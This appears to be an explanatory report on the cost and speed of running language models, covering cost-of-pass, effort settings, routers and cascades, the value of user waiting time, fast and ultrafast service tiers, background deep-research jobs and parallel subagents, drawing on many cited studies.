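The cost of an attempt is hard to predict from list prices. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran three models on the 2026 AIME without setting the effort level. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems at 21.6 cents per correct answer, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents. A typical Fable 5 call cost 10 cents, but the most expensive cost $1.99. Moon also cites a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that made 336 comparisons between models. In about a third of them, the model with the lower list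 price cost more to use, because models differ in how much they think and how many calls they make.

By the same measure, voting is rarely worth its cost. Erol and colleagues tested votes among three and four attempts on six sets of tasks, and voting did not reduce the cost-of-pass on any of them. A vote among three attempts costs three times as much as one attempt, so it would have to triple the success rate to break even, which is impossible on any problem the model already solves more than a third of the time. Asking a model to revise its own answer cut the cost-of-pass by 25% on GPQA Diamond but had no effect on the mathematics sets. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens it needs and then keep to that budget worked better, saving 67% on school mathematics and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

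The formula fails when nobody notices the errors, because it assumes that the customer can recognise a wrong answer and try again for free. Erol and colleagues show this by telling a small model to pick multiple-choice answers at random. Its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was $0.0002. The best real model's was $8.07, which includes the cost of a human expert for questions the model can't solve. In a more realistic example, the simulated workdays, DeepSeek 4.1 at low effort had the lowest cost per passed run, $0.38, but failed 84% of its runs.

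Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, also object to the assumption that repeated attempts at one question are independent. A model that succeeds on half of all questions may get the same half right every time, so retrying would never solve the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra's results support the objection, since it reached 84.0% in three tries and independent attempts would have reached 97%. The formula also ignores waiting time. When retries run one after another, both the time and the cost are divided by the success rate, and on a batch tier each retry may wait for another 24-hour window.

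### Putting a price on errors and delay

Zellinger and Thomson instead add up everything that a request costs the customer, in dollars:

total cost = token cost + price of delay × waiting time + price of an error × error rate

The price of an error is the amount that the customer would pay to avoid one mistake. Setting the totals of two options equal gives the error price above which the stronger one wins:

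break-even error price = (extra token cost + price of delay × extra waiting time) ÷ reduction in error rate

One paper compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice once a mistake costs more than a small amount, which the paper gives as $0.01 in its abstract and $0.20 in its results. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of five minutes of human work at $2.50 an hour. With delay priced at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rises to about $10 per mistake. For delay priced at $10 a minute, the paper gives a threshold of $10 in one place and $100 in another.

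Errors in professional work often cost more than that. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that one in 1,500 medical diagnosis errors leads to a malpractice payout of about $500,000, an average of $333 per error. This counts only lawsuits, and the harm to the patient could be much larger. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available.

The workday results allow the same calculation for effort settings. The table compares low with maximum effort, without a price for delay.

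| Model | Runs passed | Cost per run | Cost per passed run | Break-even price of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55.1% → 68.2% | $0.43 → $2.28 | $0.78 → $3.34 | $14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% → 47.0% | $0.33 → $2.55 | $1.63 → $5.43 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.7% → 57.3% | $1.05 → $7.54 | $2.16 → $13.16 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.7% → 50.0% | $1.70 → $7.33 | $3.89 → $14.66 | $89 |

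Low effort has the lower cost-of-pass for all four models, but maximum effort is the better choice once a failed workday costs more than $8 to $89, depending on the model. Both figures are rough because those models' gains from maximum effort could be due to chance. Switching models can be better value than raising the effort. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed more runs than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and cost about a sixth as much.

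Counting the user's waiting time changes these figures considerably. Sun, Kwon and colleagues value that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, Opus 5.5's ten extra minutes per run are worth $5.65, and its break-even rises from $8 to $29. On the easy SWE-Bench Pro tasks where Sol cost $1.24 at extra-high effort, adding the value of time spent waiting for tokens raised the total to $4.62.

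A fast tier can then save a waiting user money. At twice the price and 2.5 times the speed, the same task would cost $2.48 in tokens and $1.35 in waiting, or $3.83 in total. An ultrafast tier at six times the price and 14 times the speed would bring the total to $7.68. Both totals assume that the user does nothing else while waiting. A developer who works on something else while the agent runs gains nothing from the fast tier. Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort for straightforward tasks where speed matters most.

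### Sending each request to the right setting

A customer who knew in advance which requests were hard could use high effort only for those. A *router* makes this choice before any model answers. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), routers estimate a request's difficulty with simple rules or a small trained classifier, then choose a model. BEST-Route also chooses how many attempts a small model should make, and a separate scoring model picks the best attempt. GPT-5's router, which broke on launch day, bases its choice on a request's complexity and the tools it needs.

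A fair test compares a router with random choice. Sending a random half of requests to each of two models gives the average of their costs and accuracies, so a router is useful only if it does better. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on more than 400,000 test cases and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All were far behind an ideal router, mainly because they failed to choose models that would have answered correctly.

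*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that commercial routers are poor at judging difficulty. A router built without the faults found in commercial ones still did no better than random choice, within the margin of error. Choosing among more than two models added at most one percentage point, even with perfect knowledge of each request's difficulty. Sun, Kwon and colleagues also asked models to pick their own effort level from the task description, and the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

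Trying the cheap option first works better when a reliable check exists. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first answer failed the benchmark's own check. On Terminal-Bench, Sol succeeded on 88.6% of tasks with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and cost 17.4% less. Kimi K3 gained 11 points and cost 30.5% less. But the method raised costs for four of the eight models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from having two attempts, and few real jobs have a check as good as a benchmark's.

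Without such a check, the small model has to judge its own answer. This arrangement is called a *cascade*, and its average cost and time are

cost = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

time = small model's time + share passed on × large model's time

Zellinger and Thomson found that once an error cost more than $0.10, sending every question to the large model was usually better than using a cascade, which tries a smaller model first. Pricing delay at $0.50 a minute raised that threshold to $10, because the small model answers many questions quickly. However, a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone at error prices of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was weak on its own but unusually good at recognising its mistakes. It also graded all the answers, which may have inflated its results, although the researchers expect the effect to be small.

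Misrouting an easy request to a strong setting wastes a known number of tokens, while misrouting a hard one to a weak setting can cause an error. On Moon's AIME figures, sending a problem to Terra instead of Fable 5 saves about 19 cents. If an error costs $10, one extra error cancels the savings on 52 problems. Terra missed two problems out of 30 and Fable 5 missed none, which is one extra error in every 15 problems. At that error rate and a cost of $10 per error, a router that sends problems to Terra loses money unless it identifies most of the ones Terra would miss. If an error costs less than about $2.90, sending everything to Terra is cheaper and no router is needed.

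## Evidence from coding, deep research and background jobs

Few people sit idle for long while waiting for an answer, although pricing their waiting time at an hourly wage assumes that they do. The value of a fast tier therefore depends on what people do while they wait and on how much of the wait the model causes.

### Short waits in chat

Designers of computer systems have long worked from the rough rule that people keep their train of thought through a delay of about one second and lose attention after about ten. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested longer delays on 240 people using an assistant that ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. The first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest of the answer always followed at 25 tokens per second. Each person did either three writing tasks or three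 tasks that involved giving advice.

The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the answers. But people rated the answers as more thoughtful after longer waits, although the same model wrote them all. The ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking, and 7% called it frustrating or disruptive.

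The differences are small, and Tan and colleagues did not grade the finished work. Still, users who compare a fast tier with a standard one on general impression may prefer the slower answers even when the quality is identical, so a fair comparison has to hide the speed from them.

People were less patient when talking to virtual characters. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made the characters seem less competent and people less willing to talk to them again.

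### Waits of a minute or more

Agents often work for one to several minutes before they need the user again. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work, partly to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's log hard to follow and felt watching wasted their time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and they often stayed away longer than they intended.

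Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how long a run will take. One user said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Pu and colleagues tried using a model to predict how long each run would take, but gave up because the predictions were inaccurate and usually overestimated the time.

They then watched 16 people build small web tools with Google's Antigravity or make short videos in Google's AI Studio. The median wait was about 75 seconds. With the ordinary interface, people left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other browser tabs.

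Each person did one task with that interface and one with an added side chat that could read the agent's work and discuss the next step. With the side chat, people left the tab during only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time elsewhere, although the agent was no faster. They also reported more mental effort. The side chat's designers ran the test and had people think aloud on a shared screen, so people working alone may leave the tab more often.

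### Programmers' waiting time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was forbidden.

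Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its work. Without any waiting, the tasks would still have taken about 14% longer than without AI, so a fast tier could not have eliminated the slowdown. But these tools mostly answered short requests. One developer never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another waited a couple of minutes for larger changes. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to agents that run for several minutes.

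In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, when many were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR considers this very weak evidence, because 30% to 50% of the developers left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Some of the time measurements were also unreliable, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran and then found it hard to say how long the first one had taken.

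METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code session records from seven of its own technical staff. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this estimate, the staff finished their tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. The person with the largest speedup averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

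The method counts ten minutes of a person's time for each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. A long wait without typing counts as no time, even if the person was watching the agent, so the method overstates the saving for people who watched. It is also unclear from the records whether running more agents caused the larger saving, and some of the extra work had little value. In a sample from one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI.

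Some developers do other work while a coding agent runs. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, most of whom used Claude Code or Codex. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from leaving it to run. While an agent ran unmonitored, some planned the next job or directed other agents, and one watched YouTube. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a developer who used to do one thing at a time described working on two or three problems while waiting for the AI, and another left an agent running during meetings.

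### The cost of an hour saved

Suppose a job needs 20,000 output tokens. At 50 tokens per second they take 400 seconds, and at 125 they take 160, so the fast tier saves four minutes. If the standard price is $50 per million tokens and the fast price $100, the job costs $2 instead of $1. The user pays $1 for four minutes, or $15 for each hour saved. The length of the job makes no difference:

cost of a saved hour = 3,600 × (fast price − standard price) ÷ (1 ÷ standard speed − 1 ÷ fast speed)

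Prices here are per token and speeds are in tokens per second. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output prices of $40 and $80 per million tokens, the same speeds give a cost of $12 per hour of waiting saved. Nearly anyone who is paid while they wait would find that worth paying.

The fast tier also doubles input charges, which raises the price of each hour saved for agents. At the median that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, 20,000 output tokens take about 93 calls, each with 119,000 tokens from the prompt cache and 875 new ones. On GPT-6.2 Astra, these calls cost $5.90 at standard speed, of which only $0.80 is for output. The fast tier adds another $5.90 to save the same four minutes, or about $89 per hour saved.

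The table gives the cost of a saved hour on GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming 50 tokens per second on the standard tier, 125 on the fast tier and 750 on the ultrafast tier.

| Tier | Output charges only | Median coding-agent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 2× price | $12 | $89 |
| Ultrafast until February 2027, 3× price | $15 | $114 |
| Ultrafast from March 2027, 6× price | $39 | $285 |

METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second. Someone whose time is worth $150 an hour would gain from the fast tier in both columns, but someone whose time is worth $50 an hour would gain only when the model writes long answers from short prompts. The fast tier saves about 2.6 seconds per call, and these savings add up to four useful minutes only for someone who watches throughout.

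Faster decoding shortens only part of the job. If generation takes up a share g of the total time and runs s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − g + g ÷ s)

When generation takes 60% of a job's time, making it 2.5 times as fast makes the whole job 1.56 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.24)). A job with 400 seconds of generation then takes 7.1 minutes instead of 11.1. Even instant generation would make the job only 2.5 times as fast, because tools and other waits would still take 4.4 minutes.

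At the same 60% share, a 75-second wait like those in Pu and colleagues' study would fall to 48 seconds on the fast tier and 33 seconds on the ultrafast tier. Many users would probably still look away, since people tend to lose attention after ten seconds.

### Research and coding jobs in the background

Some products are designed for users who will leave while a job runs. One example is *deep research*, in which an agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Google's document *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes how a developer's program runs such a job.

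1. The program sends the question with a setting for background execution and receives an identification number.
2. If the user has asked to see a plan first, the agent returns one, and the user corrects or approves it.
3. The agent searches, reads and decides what to look for next until it can write the report.
4. The program checks every few seconds whether the job has finished or failed. It can also display summaries of the agent's progress.
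5. The program collects the report. The user can then ask follow-up questions, which refer to the job by its number.

Google expects most jobs to finish within 20 minutes and sets a 60-minute limit. It sells two versions, with these estimates for a typical job on the first and a demanding job on the second.

| | Deep Research | Deep Research Max |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | about 80 | up to about 160 |
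| Input tokens | about 250,000 | up to about 900,000 |
| Output tokens | about 60,000 | up to about 80,000 |
| Cost | $1 to $3 | $3 to $7 |

At 50 tokens per second, a single agent would need 20 minutes just to write 60,000 tokens. Writing could therefore account for much of the wait, though Google gives no breakdown.

OpenAI warns that its deep research models can take tens of minutes and recommends running them in the background. Its servers can notify the customer's program when a job ends, so the program doesn't have to keep checking. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, the model based on o3 cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at launch, while the one based on the smaller o4-mini cost $2 and $8.

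Background execution prevents a long job from failing when a connection times out, but it doesn't make the job cheaper. OpenAI gives a discount only if the customer also accepts a wait of up to two hours. OpenAI also keeps the response from a background job on disk for roughly 10 minutes, even for customers whose data it otherwise does not retain.

Delegated coding works in much the same way, but the developer usually has to do more preparation and checking. Run times vary widely. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer reported runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes and an advanced user reported 15 to 20 minutes, both among the longer runs in the study. Park and colleagues analysed Reddit discussions in which some users said that a good plan let their agents work for days without interruption.

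Such plans state the goal, the files the agent may change, what it must leave alone and how to tell whether the work is finished. Several developers had a second model criticise the plan before any coding began. Both this preparation and the later review take the developer's time. In a sample of 30 discussions, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about reviewing an agent's work and 74 about waiting for it. These developers seem to have more to say about reviewing the work than about waiting for it, though the counts don't measure hours spent on either.

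Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change by hand. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, one person's changes would have taken an estimated total of more than 24 hours without AI. If the estimates are roughly right, agents must have done much of that work, though the data don't show how many ran at once or on which service tier.

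### Shorter waits without faster tokens

A developer can also shorten a job by running parts of it at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early large example, built in 2025 for Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five *subagents*. Each subagent investigates one part of the question in its own context, using three or more tools at once. The lead agent combines their findings, starts more subagents if something is missing, and passes the result to another agent that adds the citations.

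Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions, a speedup of up to 10 times, compared with 1.56 times for the fast tier in the earlier example. The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, also scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test.

The gain in quality took many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more computation, which agents working in parallel can do without a longer wait.

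The test also suited a design that splits work among subagents. In Anthropic's example, the system had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, so subagents could look up different companies without waiting for one another. Anthropic notes that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run independently.

Parallel work can also waste effort. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions, and some subagents repeated one another's searches. Anthropic then added rules to the instructions, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents only for complex research. The lead agent also had to wait for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole job.

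When the work divides cleanly, parallel agents can be both cheaper and faster than the fast tier. Four subagents that each write 5,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second finish in 100 seconds, while one agent on the fast tier takes 160 seconds to write the same 20,000 tokens. The subagents' output is billed at the standard price, but part of the saving is lost if each one has to read the same background material.

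Better tool descriptions can also save time. Anthropic had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time because they avoided most of the mistakes.

Another method is to start a tool before the model has finished writing, for example by running a test suite while the model is still explaining its change. In the average request that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took 1.7 minutes and the tools 2.5. If the two overlapped completely, the request would take 2.5 minutes instead of 4.3. Real savings would be much smaller, because the model usually needs one result before it can choose the next step. A program also can't safely start a tool on a guess if that tool sends an email or deletes a file.

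### Reports from customers of fast tiers

OpenAI has published accounts from early users of its ultrafast tier, including its own engineers, who use it when a system fails. The model reads logs and recent conversations, suggests what to check next and helps prepare a fix, while the engineers decide what to deploy. It is plausible to pay several times the standard price here, because people are waiting for each answer and every minute of an outage can be expensive.

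OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With the faster model, OpenAI sees them moving towards several rounds in one working day. This can only work if the experiments are short. Chang and colleagues measured one machine-learning application in which experiments took 90% of the time, so even an instant model would make the whole job only 1.11 times as fast.

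John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants at the trading firm Jane Street, said the speed lets developers work "in a more focused and productive way" alongside the models. This fits what Pu and colleagues heard from people whose attention drifted during waits. But OpenAI chose the customers and published their comments to promote the product. Neither Crepezzi's comment nor the staff accounts includes measured times with and without the tier. A trial could assign the tier at random for each task, as METR did with access to AI. Researchers would also need to record what people did during the waits to avoid the difficulty METR had in its second experiment.

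Anthropic recommends fast mode for rapid code changes, live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long independent tasks and automated testing. Two details of Claude Code make this advice harder to follow. Turning fast mode on while the agent is working doesn't speed up the current turn. The setting also normally carries over to later sessions, so someone who turned it on to fix an urgent bug may later pay fast prices for a background job. Organisations can change this default, which Anthropic suggests for teams whose members run several sessions at once.

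### One fast agent or several slow ones

The case for working live with one fast agent is that it helps the person keep their attention on the work. Someone watching the agent can stop it before it builds on a mistake. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study also read along so that they would still understand their own code. Short waits leave less time to get absorbed in something else.

The argument for running several slow agents assumes that the person's time is scarcer than the agents' time. Suppose each task takes an agent 20 minutes and needs 10 minutes of human planning and review. With one agent at standard speed, the person finishes two tasks an hour. If a fast tier makes each run 1.56 times as fast, the person finishes 2.6. With three agents at standard speed, the person is always planning or reviewing and finishes six. Generating tokens faster would not raise that number,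 because the person has no time to review more work.

This assumes that the tasks are independent and that switching between them takes no time. If each switch took five minutes, the person would finish four tasks an hour. The advantage over a single fast agent would disappear only if each switch took about 13 minutes, the length of the shortened run. In general, starting another task while waiting is worthwhile if switching takes less time than the wait.

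For a 20-minute run, switching to other work is usually worthwhile, and the agent can stay on the standard tier or even a cheaper one. For a 75-second wait, which a fast tier might cut to 48, switching isn't worthwhile if refocusing takes a minute. Fast tiers are therefore most useful for short exchanges in quick succession, as in live debugging. The gains from parallel agents also depend on how much review each task needs. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers spent more than twice as much time checking the AI's work as waiting for it.
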